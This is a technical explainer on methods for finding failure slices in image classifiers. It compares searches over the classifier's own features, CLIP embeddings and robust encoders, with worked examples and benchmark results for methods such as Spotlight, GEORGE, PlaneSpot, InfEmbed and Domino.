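# Which image representation to use when searching for the groups of images a classifier gets wrong: its own features, CLIP and self-supervised encoders, or adversarially robust encoders

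## What is a failure slice, and why does finding one depend on how images are represented?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as breeds of dog. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test images it gets right. Because accuracy is an average, a classifier that is right nine times in ten may be almost always right on most pictures but wrong half the time on one kind. Pictures of that kind form a failure slice, which is a group of images that share a recognisable property and that the classifier gets wrong much more often than other images. Failure slices are also called "blindspots", "error slices" or "failure modes". A slice discovery method is an algorithm that takes a classifier and a set of labelled images and returns candidate failure slices, without being told which properties to look for.

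*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) describes a well-known failure slice in a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The classifier's overall AUC, the probability that it ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, was 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed the missed cases noticed that many showed no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 on collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 on those without one. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients already being treated. The failure slice was the untreated patients, for whom the diagnosis matters most.

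### Why a list of errors is not a slice

Formal definitions of a slice add a second condition to the high error rate. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, start from a classifier *f* and a set of labelled images *D*. A failure slice is then a subset Ψ of *D* that is coherent and for which

p(f, Ψ) ≪ p(f, D \ Ψ),

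where *p* is some measure of performance, such as accuracy, and D \ Ψ is the rest of the images. Coherence is the degree to which the images in a group share one property that a person can name. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, put a number on the gap: in their experiments with trained classifiers, accuracy inside the slice had to be more than ten percentage points lower than outside it.

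A plain list of a classifier's mistakes has an error rate of 100%, but it is not a coherent group. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon et al. (2021) trained a classifier to predict perceived gender from photographs of faces, then looked at the images with the highest loss, meaning those where the classifier gave the least probability to the correct answer. These were a mix of faces that were covered, badly lit, blurred or half out of the frame. When they searched instead for regions of similar images with high average loss, one region contained faces in profile, another mostly young children, and a third faces in shadow.

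The same difficulty arises with ordinary objects. *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, describes a standard classifier that makes 155 errors when picking out cars among 50,000 images. Looking through the 155 images is slow and yields little, partly because several are mislabeled cars. Their slice discovery method, Domino, returned groups such as car interiors, vintage trucks and police vehicles, along with one group whose members seemed to have nothing in common. A developer who knows that the classifier fails on car interiors can collect more photographs of them, whereas an unsorted set of errors doesn't show what to collect.

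### The common procedure

Comparing raw pixels is a poor way to find similar images, because moving a dog slightly to the left changes nearly every pixel. Slice discovery methods therefore start by using a model, called an encoder, to represent each image as a vector of numbers, called an embedding. They treat images as similar when their embeddings are close together.

Every neural-network classifier contains an encoder. The network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, and the final layer converts the last list into a score for each category. The layer just before the final one is the penultimate layer. Plumb and colleagues split the classifier there into two functions. The first, *g*, maps the image to the *d* numbers of the penultimate layer, and the second, *h*, maps those numbers to a confidence in a category. In the rest of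 this discussion, "the classifier's own features" means the vector *g(x)* for an image *x*. In the face classifier of d'Eon and colleagues, *d* was 512. An external encoder is one trained separately from the classifier under test.

After computing the embeddings, many methods reduce the number of dimensions, since clustering tends to be easier with fewer. They then group the images, using the classifier's errors either to form the groups or to rank them afterwards. Finally, a person can look at each group and describe it, though some methods use a language model for this.

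Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran the whole procedure on photographs of 93 dog breeds. The classifier was right on 90% of the 887 test images. They embedded the images with a CLIP-type model, which has an image encoder and a text encoder trained to place matching images and captions close together in one space. They subtracted each breed's average embedding from the embeddings of its images to give the surroundings more weight, reduced the result to ten dimensions, and used a clustering algorithm to find dense groups. The algorithm found nine groups and left 469 images, more than half, ungrouped. A generative model then produced five descriptive terms for each group from a collage of its images.

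One of the nine groups was a very coherent set of 35 images of dogs in snow. The classifier got 94% of them right, which is better than average, so the embedding had captured a property that gave the classifier no trouble. The worst group held 14 images with blur and cluttered backgrounds, and accuracy there was 71%, or four errors where the average rate would give one or two. Because this was the worst of nine groups, the difference could be partly chance, so the group is a lead worth following up rather than an established slice.

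Alblas and colleagues formed their groups without looking at the errors and computed accuracy afterwards. Domino uses the errors while forming groups, by fitting its clusters to the embeddings, the true labels and the classifier's predictions. A weight controls how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embeddings. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower it when the groups look incoherent and to raise it when the groups are coherent but the classifier does well on them.

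### Three causes of slices, and a way to score the search

Slices differ in why the classifier fails on them. Eyuboglu and colleagues, building on the medical work, distinguish three causes.

A classifier fails on a rare slice because the training set has too few examples of that slice to affect what the classifier learns. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe a hip-fracture detector that caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 91.1% of an uncommon type that made up 13% of them.

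A classifier fails on a correlation slice because it relies on something that usually appears with the category, and each image in the slice has only one of the two. If a classifier relies on drains to detect collapsed lungs, the slice consists of collapsed lungs without a drain and healthy lungs with one.

In a noisy-label slice, the training labels are often wrong. For example, the X-rays in one large collection of bone and joint images are labeled only "normal" or "abnormal". A radiologist who checked them found that only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease had been labeled abnormal. A classifier trained on this collection reached an AUC of 0.76 on that disease, compared with 0.91 overall.

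The causes can overlap. Snow may be rare in a set of dog photographs, and if the few snow scenes mostly show huskies, the classifier may also learn to treat snow as evidence of a husky.

In real data, nobody has a complete list of a classifier's slices, so nobody can tell what a method missed. Researchers therefore test methods on planted slices, which they create on purpose. Eyuboglu and colleagues created one by selecting photographs of celebrities so that wearing a necktie and wearing eyeglasses had a correlation of 0.8, then training a classifier to detect neckties. The planted slice is people with glasses and no tie. The classifier was right for 51.9% of them, compared with 99.1% of all people without a tie. Domino received the images and the classifier's outputs, but no record of who wore glasses.

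The score is precision-at-10. A method ranks the images in each slice it returns by how strongly they belong there, and precision-at-10 is the share of the top ten that belong to the planted slice. If a method returns several candidate slices, the best one counts. In the necktie example, all ten people wore glasses and no tie, so the score was 100%. Precision-at-10 doesn't measure how much of the planted slice the method found, and the next example shows another weakness.

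### A worked example: dogs in snow

Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 dog photographs by breed and gets 100 wrong. Snow scenes account for 150 of the photographs and 60 of the errors. The error rate is 40% (60/150) in snow and 4.7% (40/850) elsewhere. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) pair a group's error rate with its error coverage, the share of all errors that fall inside it. The snow scenes have an error coverage of 60%, so they are a serious failure slice by either measure. Whether a method finds this slice depends on how the embedding arranges the photographs.

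The first example is an embedding that separates snow scenes from the other images. Clustering gives a snow group of 150 images with 60 errors and another group of 850 with 40. Plumb and colleagues rank groups by error rate times number of errors, which is 24 for the snow group and about 1.9 for the other. The snow group therefore ranks first, and precision-at-10 is close to 100%.

Now suppose the embedding groups the photographs by breed, with ten breeds of 100 images each and the snow scenes spread evenly among them. Each group then has six errors among its 15 snow scenes and four among its 85 other scenes. Every group is coherent and has an error rate of 10%, so none stands out. Alblas and colleagues subtracted the breed averages from their embeddings to avoid this situation, because the embeddings had clustered strongly by breed.

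The last embedding is a single number, the classifier's confidence in the correct breed. Errors gather at the low end, so a method can easily return a group with a very high error rate. But the group mixes errors of every sort, and about 60% of them are snow scenes because 60 of the 100 errors are. Precision-at-10 would be near 60%, even though the embedding contains nothing to separate a husky in a snowdrift from a blurred terrier on a sofa. Someone looking at the top ten would see six snowy pictures and four assorted ones, and would have to suspect snow already to count the snow scenes and notice that 60% is four times their share of the whole set.

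Such a group also exaggerates the failure. It leaves out the 90 snow scenes that the classifier got right, so the classifier appears to fail on every snow scene when it fails on 40% of them. Plumb and colleagues warn of the same problem with an example in which a classifier is right on 90% of the pictures of zebras with people. A method that returns only the other 10% makes the accuracy on these pictures look like zero.

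Eyuboglu and colleagues tested a baseline close to the confidence-only case, which uses no embedding and sorts images by true label and predicted label. On correlation slices in photographs, it beat Domino's clustering. The necktie example shows how this could happen. People wrongly classified as wearing a tie are mostly people with glasses, so grouping the false positives already comes close to isolating the slice. A good precision-at-10 on a correlation slice is therefore weaker evidence of a good embedding than it looks. *AIA$^{2}$* (2026) makes the general point in a setting with a text encoder, noting that clustering on content alone ignores what the model does, while clustering on predictions alone groups unrelated inputs together.

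### What the main methods embed

Researchers have used three kinds of embedding. The first is the classifier's own features. Spotlight (d'Eon and colleagues) and PlaneSpot (Plumb and colleagues) both search these features. GEORGE, from *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), does too, but its main purpose is to train better classifiers once it has found the groups.

Representations can also come from external encoders trained on large general collections. Domino uses CLIP, which has since become a common choice. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), for example, uses it for the main image experiments and cites earlier practice as the reason. Other external encoders, such as the DINO family, are self-supervised, meaning they learn from images without labels or captions.

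Barlow, from Singla and colleagues, uses an adversarially robust encoder, a network trained to keep its output the same when an image is changed slightly in ways chosen to mislead it. The advantage is that people can more easily recognise what each of the encoder's features responds to.

| Method | Source | What it embeds images with | How it forms groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | d'Eon and colleagues | The classifier's own features | Searches for a region of high loss |
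| GEORGE | Sohoni and colleagues | The classifier's own features | Clusters within each class |
| PlaneSpot | Plumb and colleagues | The classifier's own features, reduced to two dimensions | Clusters position and confidence together |
| Domino | Eyuboglu and colleagues | CLIP | Clusters embeddings, labels and predictions together |
| Barlow | Singla and colleagues | A robust encoder | Fits a small decision tree that predicts errors |

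A classifier's own features show what the classifier responds to, while an external encoder shows what else the images have in common. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar split in a version of Domino, where the predictions provide information relevant to the task and CLIP adds unrelated properties, such as image artifacts. Giving the predictions more weight widened the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups, but beyond a certain point the groups became less pure.

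Sohoni and colleagues give a reason to use the classifier's own features. The classifier's prediction is a fixed function of these features, so if two groups within a class had the same feature distribution, the classifier would do equally well on both. A difference in error rate therefore implies some separation between the groups, and a larger difference implies more. The argument is sound, but this separation doesn't guarantee that clustering will isolate either group. In the confidence-only embedding of the dog photographs, snow scenes are 60% of the errors and 10% of the correct answers, so they are separable to some degree, but no cluster isolates them.

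*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) objects to external encoders, arguing that explanations from a separate model have no connection with the classifier's own decision process and can name the wrong cause. *HiBug2* (2025) raises a more practical difficulty, that spaces like CLIP's entangle many attributes, which makes it hard to cluster images by the one that matters for the task. The first objection also applies to a robust encoder when the classifier under test is an ordinary one. Singla and colleagues accept this, and in that case they treat the encoder's features as attributes of the data that the classifier may or may not use.

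There may also be failures that no learned embedding reveals. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that deep networks learn to disregard irregularities in the image signal, so failures caused by those irregularities form no cluster in an embedding. They instead clustered X-rays by how each image's signal divides between coarse structure and fine detail. The classifier's AUC varied more across these clusters than across random groups, at times nearly twice as much. This links failures to the image signal, but because the comparison was with random groups, it doesn't show that an embedding would have missed them. Some embeddings do reflect image quality. When Alblas and colleagues added artificial rain, snow, blur and black bars to their dog photographs, the CLIP-type embeddings formed three clusters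 that largely matched the type of damage, at both the mildest and most severe settings. Those changes were easy to see, though, and the shifts that concern Halimi and colleagues are subtler.

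## What do a classifier's own features reveal about its errors, and what do they discard?

In a typical network, the final layer scores category *c* as w_c · g(x) + b_c, where *g(x)* is the classifier's own features for image *x*, and the vector w_c and the number b_c are learned in training. The scores depend on the image only through these features, so anything in the image that leads to a wrong answer must affect them. If snow makes the classifier mistake a husky for a malamute, it has moved the husky's features towards those of the malamutes.

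Training does little to preserve any other information. It raises the score of the correct category above the others. A husky with a low husky score has a high loss, so training pushes its features towards those of other huskies. A difference that changes no score, such as a fence in the background, has no effect on the loss. Variation within a category therefore tends to shrink.

### Neural collapse and what survives it

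Neural collapse is the extreme form of this compression. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of network on seven standard image datasets, and continued long after the networks had all but stopped making mistakes on the training images. Within each category, the features of the training images converged towards a single point, the category's average. The averages moved to equal distances from one another, and the classifier's decision came down to picking the nearest one. Later studies often measure the convergence within categories by

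NC1 = tr(W B⁺) / C,

where C is the number of categories, W is the covariance of the features around their own category's average, B is the covariance of the category averages around the overall average, B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of B, and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. In effect, NC1 is the spread within categories divided by the spread between them. It is zero when every image lies exactly on its category's average.

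Theory gives reasons to expect collapse. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025), summarizing earlier work, states that collapse is provably optimal for standard supervised objectives. *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (Wu and Mondelli, 2025) proves that a three-layer network's features nearly collapse within each category whenever the training loss and its gradient are both small.

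If collapse were complete, huskies in snow and huskies indoors would share one point, and the features could not separate them. But Papyan and colleagues measured training images, and new images behave differently. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, distinguish two ways collapse could extend to new images. In the strong form, every new image would land on the point of its correct category, so even a classifier trained on ten images would have to be nearly perfect. In the weak form, every new image would land on one of the points, possibly the wrong one. Weak collapse would be bad for slice discovery, because a husky mistaken for a malamute because of snow could land on the same point as one mistaken for a malamute because of blur. In their experiments, training images often collapsed, but test images showed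 neither form of collapse. They also found settings in which more collapse on the training images made the features less useful for a different task, so some information seems to be lost.

Even collapsed features can contain finer structure. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five pairs such as "airplane or dog". They trained a network on the five merged labels until its features collapsed into five clusters, then reduced each cluster to two dimensions and split it in two. A linear classifier trained on the ten recovered groups reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten categories, about the same as a network trained on all ten labels. The structure was still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

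However, airplanes and dogs are easy to tell apart. When Yang and colleagues used natural groupings from a larger dataset, the features mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, but kept buses and trains separate from bicycles. VGG, an older network design, also lacked the structure. A failure slice often differs from the rest of its category only in background or lighting, so the natural groupings probably better indicate which differences the features preserve.

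Ordinary training may not reach collapse at all. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned networks on two datasets often used to study failure slices. The task in Waterbirds is to tell land-birds from water-birds, mostly shown on matching backgrounds, and the task in CelebA is to classify celebrities' hair colour. NC1 did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps, and its values on training and held-out images were within a factor of ten of each other. However, the team computed NC1 from 100,352 numbers per image, the size of the network's feature map before it averages over positions in the image. Some of the variation is therefore probably about where things are in the image, which the usual embedding of 2,048 numbers discards.

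The network's design also affects how distinctly its features cluster. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) reports that features from vision transformers, a newer type of network, form less distinct clusters than features from similarly accurate ResNets, which most of the experiments here use.

### Why the search needs new images

Training images are a poor place to look for failures, because a network makes few errors on them and labels some of them correctly only because it has memorised them. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) measure an image's memorisation by how much more often networks label it correctly when it is in the training set than when it is left out. They estimate that 18,099 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100 had a memorisation value above 0.25, where 1 is complete memorisation.

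They then checked whether the memorisation happens in the final layer or earlier. They kept the penultimate features of a network trained on all the images and trained a new final layer on them 4,000 times, each time using a random 70% of the images. If the final layer were memorising, it should have misclassified the unusual images left out of each selection. Only 38 images now scored above 0.25. The features of the memorised images already lay close to those of other images with the same label.

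A memorised training photograph of a husky in snow therefore has features similar to those of ordinary huskies, while a new photograph of the same kind may not. Clustering the training images could miss a snow slice that is obvious in new ones.

Mislabeled images show the same effect in a different form. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) examined a network trained with half of its labels shuffled. The early and intermediate layers grouped images by their true category, and signs of memorisation appeared only in the final layers. Nguyen, Levie and Lienen (2022) argue in *Memorization-Dilation* that memorising wrong labels also seems to spread out a category's features, which would otherwise collapse towards a single point. So in a group of mislabeled training images, the penultimate-layer features partly reflect the wrong labels. Plumb and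 colleagues ran all the methods they compared on held-out images, because performance on those images is a better guide to performance in use.

### Three ways to search the features

Spotlight looks for one region of the feature space at a time. The region has a centre μ and a precision τ, and image *i*, with features xᵢ, gets the weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0).

The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/√τ. If ℓᵢ is the classifier's loss on image *i*, Spotlight chooses μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss

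Σᵢ kᵢℓᵢ / Σᵢ kᵢ, subject to Σᵢ kᵢ ≥ S.

Without the minimum size S, the best region would be a tiny one around the single worst image. d'Eon and colleagues start with a region that covers the whole dataset and replace the strict minimum with a penalty, which they relax gradually so that the region can shrink. To find another region, they reduce each image's loss in proportion to its weight in the region just found, then search again. They tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data and chose 2% for images, because smaller regions showed no common theme and larger ones included too much.

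They ran Spotlight on a standard network's features for 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. Each region it found covered a broad theme within which the network confused categories: people at work, tools, green plants (often hiding an animal), food and people posing, and dogs. Each took under a minute to find. They also divided the same features into 50 clusters without using the losses, and none had as high an average loss as Spotlight's first region.

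Spotlight searches all categories together, so it can find confusions that cross categories, but it may miss correlation slices. d'Eon and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises land and water instead of birds. Its features would mostly describe backgrounds, so a water-bird on land would have features similar to those of land-birds on land. The network classifies most of those land-birds correctly, so the average loss around the water-bird would be low.

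GEORGE searches within each category, where the same water-bird should stand out from the other water-birds. Sohoni and colleagues first reduce the features with UMAP, which is designed to map many dimensions to a few while keeping neighbours together. They found that standard clustering often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and these are often the groups the classifier gets wrong. They therefore divide the images into more clusters than appear necessary and filter out the spurious ones. They set the number of clusters automatically using the silhouette score, which compares an image's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster.

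On Waterbirds, only 5% of the water-birds appear on land. In every trial, one of GEORGE's clusters contained about 91% or more of these birds, but they may have made up as little as 19% of that cluster. That is nearly four times their share of all water-birds, yet someone looking through the cluster might see mostly water-birds on water. The clusters were more useful as a warning that the classifier did worse on some images. Its accuracy was 97.3% overall but 76.8% on the worst cluster, compared with 63.3% on the worst true group.

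Sohoni and colleagues fit these clusters to training images because they need groups for retraining the classifier. The clusters were informative, which fits Hill and colleagues' finding that features don't collapse on this dataset under ordinary training. But searching within categories has its own drawbacks. The method failed on the ImageNet photographs, which had only 50 images per category. When d'Eon and colleagues tried it on faces, the images in each of the worst clusters shared a label and little else.

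PlaneSpot also processes one category at a time. Plumb and colleagues reduce the features to two dimensions with scvis and rescale both coordinates to between 0 and 1. They add the classifier's confidence in the correct category, multiplied by a weight *w*, as a third coordinate. They then divide the images into groups with a Gaussian mixture, which models the data as overlapping bell-shaped clouds. They choose the number of groups using the Bayesian information criterion, which balances the model's fit against its complexity.

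SpotCheck is a benchmark of artificial images in which a network must detect squares among other shapes. Each network has one to three planted slices. A group returned by a method matches a slice if at least 80% of the group's images come from that slice, and the method recovers the slice if its matching groups cover at least 80% of it. The discovery rate is the share of planted slices recovered, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that match no planted slice. PlaneSpot had a discovery rate of 0.88 and a false discovery rate of 0.02, compared with 0.79 and 0.09 for Spotlight. On real photographs, with both thresholds lowered to 50%, the discovery rate was 0.48 for PlaneSpot and 0.14 for Spotlight. Both methods used the classifier's own features, so a low score for one method doesn't show that the features lack the information needed to find the slices.

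SpotCheck is a favourable test for a classifier's own features. Plumb and colleagues planted each slice by mislabelling its training images, and the networks learned to get nearly all of the slice wrong, which required distinguishing it from other images with the same true label. A network can fail on a rare slice without learning to distinguish it. Separately, several known slices were visible in PlaneSpot's two-dimensional maps of real datasets but were too small or oddly shaped for standard clustering to return.

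### Grouping images by the training examples behind their predictions

All three methods measure how similar two images are by the distance between their features. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, 2023) instead compare images by the training examples that affected their predictions. They designed their method, InfEmbed, to find groups in which the classifier is "wrong for the same reason".

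It relies on influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test image *z* would change if the developer removed a training image *z′* and retrained the classifier. The estimate is

I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Computing this for every training image would give each test image a very long list of influences. Wang and colleagues instead approximate H⁻¹ and derive a vector of 100 numbers for each image, such that multiplying the vectors of two images entry by entry and adding up the results gives the influence of one on the other. Images with similar vectors have similar lists of influences. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then groups the vectors.

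The connection with ordinary features is clearest when the gradient covers only the final layer. Leaving aside the rescaling by H, the similarity of two images is then

(y − p) · (y′ − p′) × g(x) · g(x′).

Here *y* is the true label, written as 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others, and *p* is the list of predicted probabilities. The first factor measures how similar the mistakes are, and the second measures how similar the features are.

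With three breeds in the order husky, malamute, samoyed, a husky with predicted probabilities (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) has an error vector of (0.9, −0.8, −0.1). Another husky, with probabilities (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), has (0.8, −0.7, −0.1), and the first factor for the pair is 1.29. If the second husky were correctly classified with probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the factor would be about 0.03. If the second husky were instead a malamute mistaken for a husky, with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the factor would be −1.43. InfEmbed therefore tends to group images with the same true label and the same wrong prediction, without the adjustable weight that Domino needs to do so.

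Wang and colleagues compared InfEmbed with Domino, which uses CLIP embeddings, on 1,235 trained models with planted slices. The scores are precision-at-10.

| Data | Cause of the slice | InfEmbed | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Rare | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Photographs | Correlation | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Photographs | Noisy labels | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Medical images | Rare | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Medical images | Correlation | 0.62 | 0.60 |
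| Medical images | Noisy labels | 0.73 | 0.58 |

The gains were largest on rare slices. Domino scored higher only on noisy labels in medical time series, by 0.90 to 0.81. The two methods differ in both their features and how they use the errors, so these figures don't show how much each contributes to the advantage. InfEmbed also had better coherence scores for 1,219 of the models, but this is weak evidence because its clustering minimises that same quantity.

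InfEmbed had a discovery rate of 0.91 on a version of SpotCheck with fewer features, compared with 0.85 for PlaneSpot. This gap is smaller than the uncertainty of 0.09 that Wang and colleagues report for InfEmbed. InfEmbed's false discovery rate was 0.15, about twice PlaneSpot's 0.07.

InfEmbed can also point to a likely cause of a group's errors by listing the training images that most increase the loss on that group. On ImageNet, one of its groups mixed vine snakes with analog clocks, which a person sorting photographs by content would be unlikely to put together. The training images that most increased the loss on this group came from various categories, but all contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake.

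In another test, Wang and colleagues added a mark to every training X-ray from one age group and left the test X-rays unmarked. The classifier then failed on test X-rays from that age group. The cause was the missing mark, so nothing in those images could reveal it, but about 80% of the most harmful training images had the mark.

### What these methods require

Spotlight, GEORGE and PlaneSpot need the activations of the penultimate layer, so a developer who can only send images to a classifier and receive predictions cannot use them. InfEmbed also needs the network's weights and at least part of the training data, and it is slower. Most of its computing time goes into approximating H⁻¹, which took 500 steps in the experiments. To save time, Wang and colleagues sometimes used the gradients of only a few layers.

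An advantage of using the classifier's own features is that these methods don't need a second model that already represents the subject well. Wang and colleagues' main argument against external encoders is that such encoders may not suit an unfamiliar kind of image, or may not exist for data such as audio. d'Eon and colleagues ran Spotlight unchanged on product reviews and film ratings. In the product reviews, it found a group written in Spanish that a classifier trained on English had consistently marked as negative.

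However, the groups come without descriptions, because a classifier's features are connected to language only through the category names. Identifying what a group's images share can take expert knowledge. On chest X-rays, d'Eon and colleagues recognised two of Spotlight's groups, one with a letter "R" at the side of the image and one with very high contrast, though both were fairly easy to spot in a list of the worst errors. They could not identify what the images in the other groups had in common, and noted that a radiologist might have.

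## What do CLIP embeddings add?

CLIP can supply the descriptions that groups from Spotlight and PlaneSpot lack. Because it places images and phrases in the same space, a program can measure how close a group of photographs is to a phrase such as "a photo of a dog in snow". CLIP is also trained independently of the classifier under test, so its embeddings may retain properties that the classifier's own features have lost.

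### How CLIP learns from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for images whose text contained at least one of 500,000 queries, a list that started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia.

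OpenAI first tried to train CLIP to predict the words of each caption, which is hard because people describe similar pictures in very different ways. It then switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its caption. This made training about four times as efficient as predicting an unordered set of the caption's words.

An image encoder turns image *i* into a vector xᵢ, and a text encoder turns its caption into a vector yᵢ. Both vectors have length 1, so xᵢ · yⱼ is their cosine similarity, which is higher the more closely they point in the same direction. For a batch of N pairs, the loss for matching images to captions is

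L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ · yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ / τ) ].

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption. The loss for matching captions to images has the same form with the roles swapped, and training minimises the average of the two. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Radford and colleagues let training adjust it, with a minimum of 1/100, and *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports 1/100 as its final value. At that temperature, a caption whose similarity is 0.01 higher than another's is 2.7 times as probable.

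The real batches held 32,768 pairs, but three are enough to show how the loss works. Suppose the similarities are as follows.

| Image | "a husky in the snow" | "a husky on a sofa" | "a terrier on a sofa" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky in snow | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Husky on sofa | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Terrier on sofa | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

For the husky in snow, dividing by τ gives 30, 28 and 25, which become probabilities of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. The loss for this image is −log 0.88, or 0.13. The other two images have losses of 0.07 and 0.05, so the average is 0.08. Matching captions to images happens to give the same average.

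If the image encoder recorded only the breed, the two husky photographs would have identical embeddings and therefore identical probabilities for every caption. If the snow caption had probability *p*, the sofa caption could have at most 1 − *p*, so the average loss on these two images would be at least log 2 (about 0.69), compared with 0.10 in the table. Training therefore pushes the encoder to record snow and sofas as well as breeds. Training a breed classifier doesn't do this, because both photographs have the same label.

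The pressure applies only to things that captions mention. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, point out that the image encoder has no access to the caption, so it does best by giving most weight to whatever a caption is likely to mention, which is usually the main object. They tested this explanation on artificial images of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size and thickness. They trained five models, each with a different property that all its captions mentioned, and each model's embeddings were biased towards that property.

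The bias towards objects over attributes depends on how likely people are to mention something when it is in the picture, not on how often the word occurs overall. In one large web collection, captions mention attributes such as colours more often than objects. Yet most of the 98 existing models that Schrodi and colleagues examined favoured objects, though models trained on more data did so less.

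This bias makes slices that depend on an image's surroundings harder to find. Alblas and colleagues counteracted it by subtracting each breed's average embedding, which lowered the silhouette score for grouping the images by breed from 0.64 to −0.13, so breed no longer dominated the embeddings.

### How Domino forms its groups

Domino assumes that every image belongs to one of several hidden clusters. Each cluster *Sⱼ* has a share of the images, a bell-shaped distribution of embeddings, a probability for each true label and a probability for each predicted label. Within a cluster, the model treats the embedding, label and prediction as independent. For images with embeddings zᵢ, true labels yᵢ and predictions ŷᵢ, Domino maximises

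Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ.

It does this by alternating between estimating how likely each image is to belong to each cluster and updating the clusters to fit those estimates.

The weight γ is necessary because an embedding has many dimensions and a prediction is a single value. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that clustering often failed when they added the classifier's loss to the embedding as one extra dimension, because the other dimensions outweighed it. Their own method reduces large embeddings to 128 dimensions and sets γ to 10.

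In a made-up example, two clusters have centres half a standard deviation apart in each of the 128 dimensions, and a photograph is typical of cluster A. On average, its embedding favours cluster A by 16 units of log-probability. The classifier called the photograph a malamute, as it does for 10% of the images in cluster A and 90% of those in cluster B. This prediction favours cluster B by log 9, or 2.2 units. With γ at 1, the embedding outweighs the prediction and the photograph goes to cluster A, but with γ at 10 the prediction counts for 22 units and the photograph goes to cluster B. Domino would ignore the errors if γ were 0, and would do little more than sort images by true and predicted label if γ were very large.

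The initial clusters also affect the result. When Eyuboglu and colleagues started from clusters of similar embeddings, the final groups mixed different kinds of error with correct predictions. They therefore start each cluster with images that mostly share one true label and one predicted label. They fit 25 clusters and return those where the distribution of predictions differs most from the distribution of true labels. A cluster made up of equal numbers of huskies classified as malamutes and malamutes classified as huskies would score zero on this ranking, even though every prediction in it is wrong. Grouping images by true and predicted label at the start makes such mixed clusters less likely.

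Eyuboglu and colleagues compared clustering methods on the same CLIP embeddings. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, their method, Domino, had an average precision-at-10 of 0.64, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best. This result supports Domino's clustering method, but measuring how much CLIP contributes requires tests that change the embedding and keep the clustering method fixed.

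### How Domino describes a group

Domino chooses a description from a prepared list of phrases. It averages the image embeddings in the group, weighted by how strongly each image belongs, and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common category. It then selects the phrase with embedding *t* that maximises

t · (z̄_slice − z̄_category).

Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a group of huskies in snow might be "a photo of a husky". Subtracting the average husky embedding leaves mostly what is unusual about the group, which is the snow.

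For the celebrity photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues wrote about thirty templates with blanks, such as "a photo of a [blank] woman". A language model filled in the blanks to produce 100,000 phrases, and the researchers kept the 10,000 most plausible. For ImageNet, they put each of the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia into "a photo of [blank]".

They counted a description as correct if it contained the name of the planted slice or a synonym.

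| Cause of the slice | Correct phrase ranked first | Correct phrase in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisy labels | 39.0% | 48.7% |

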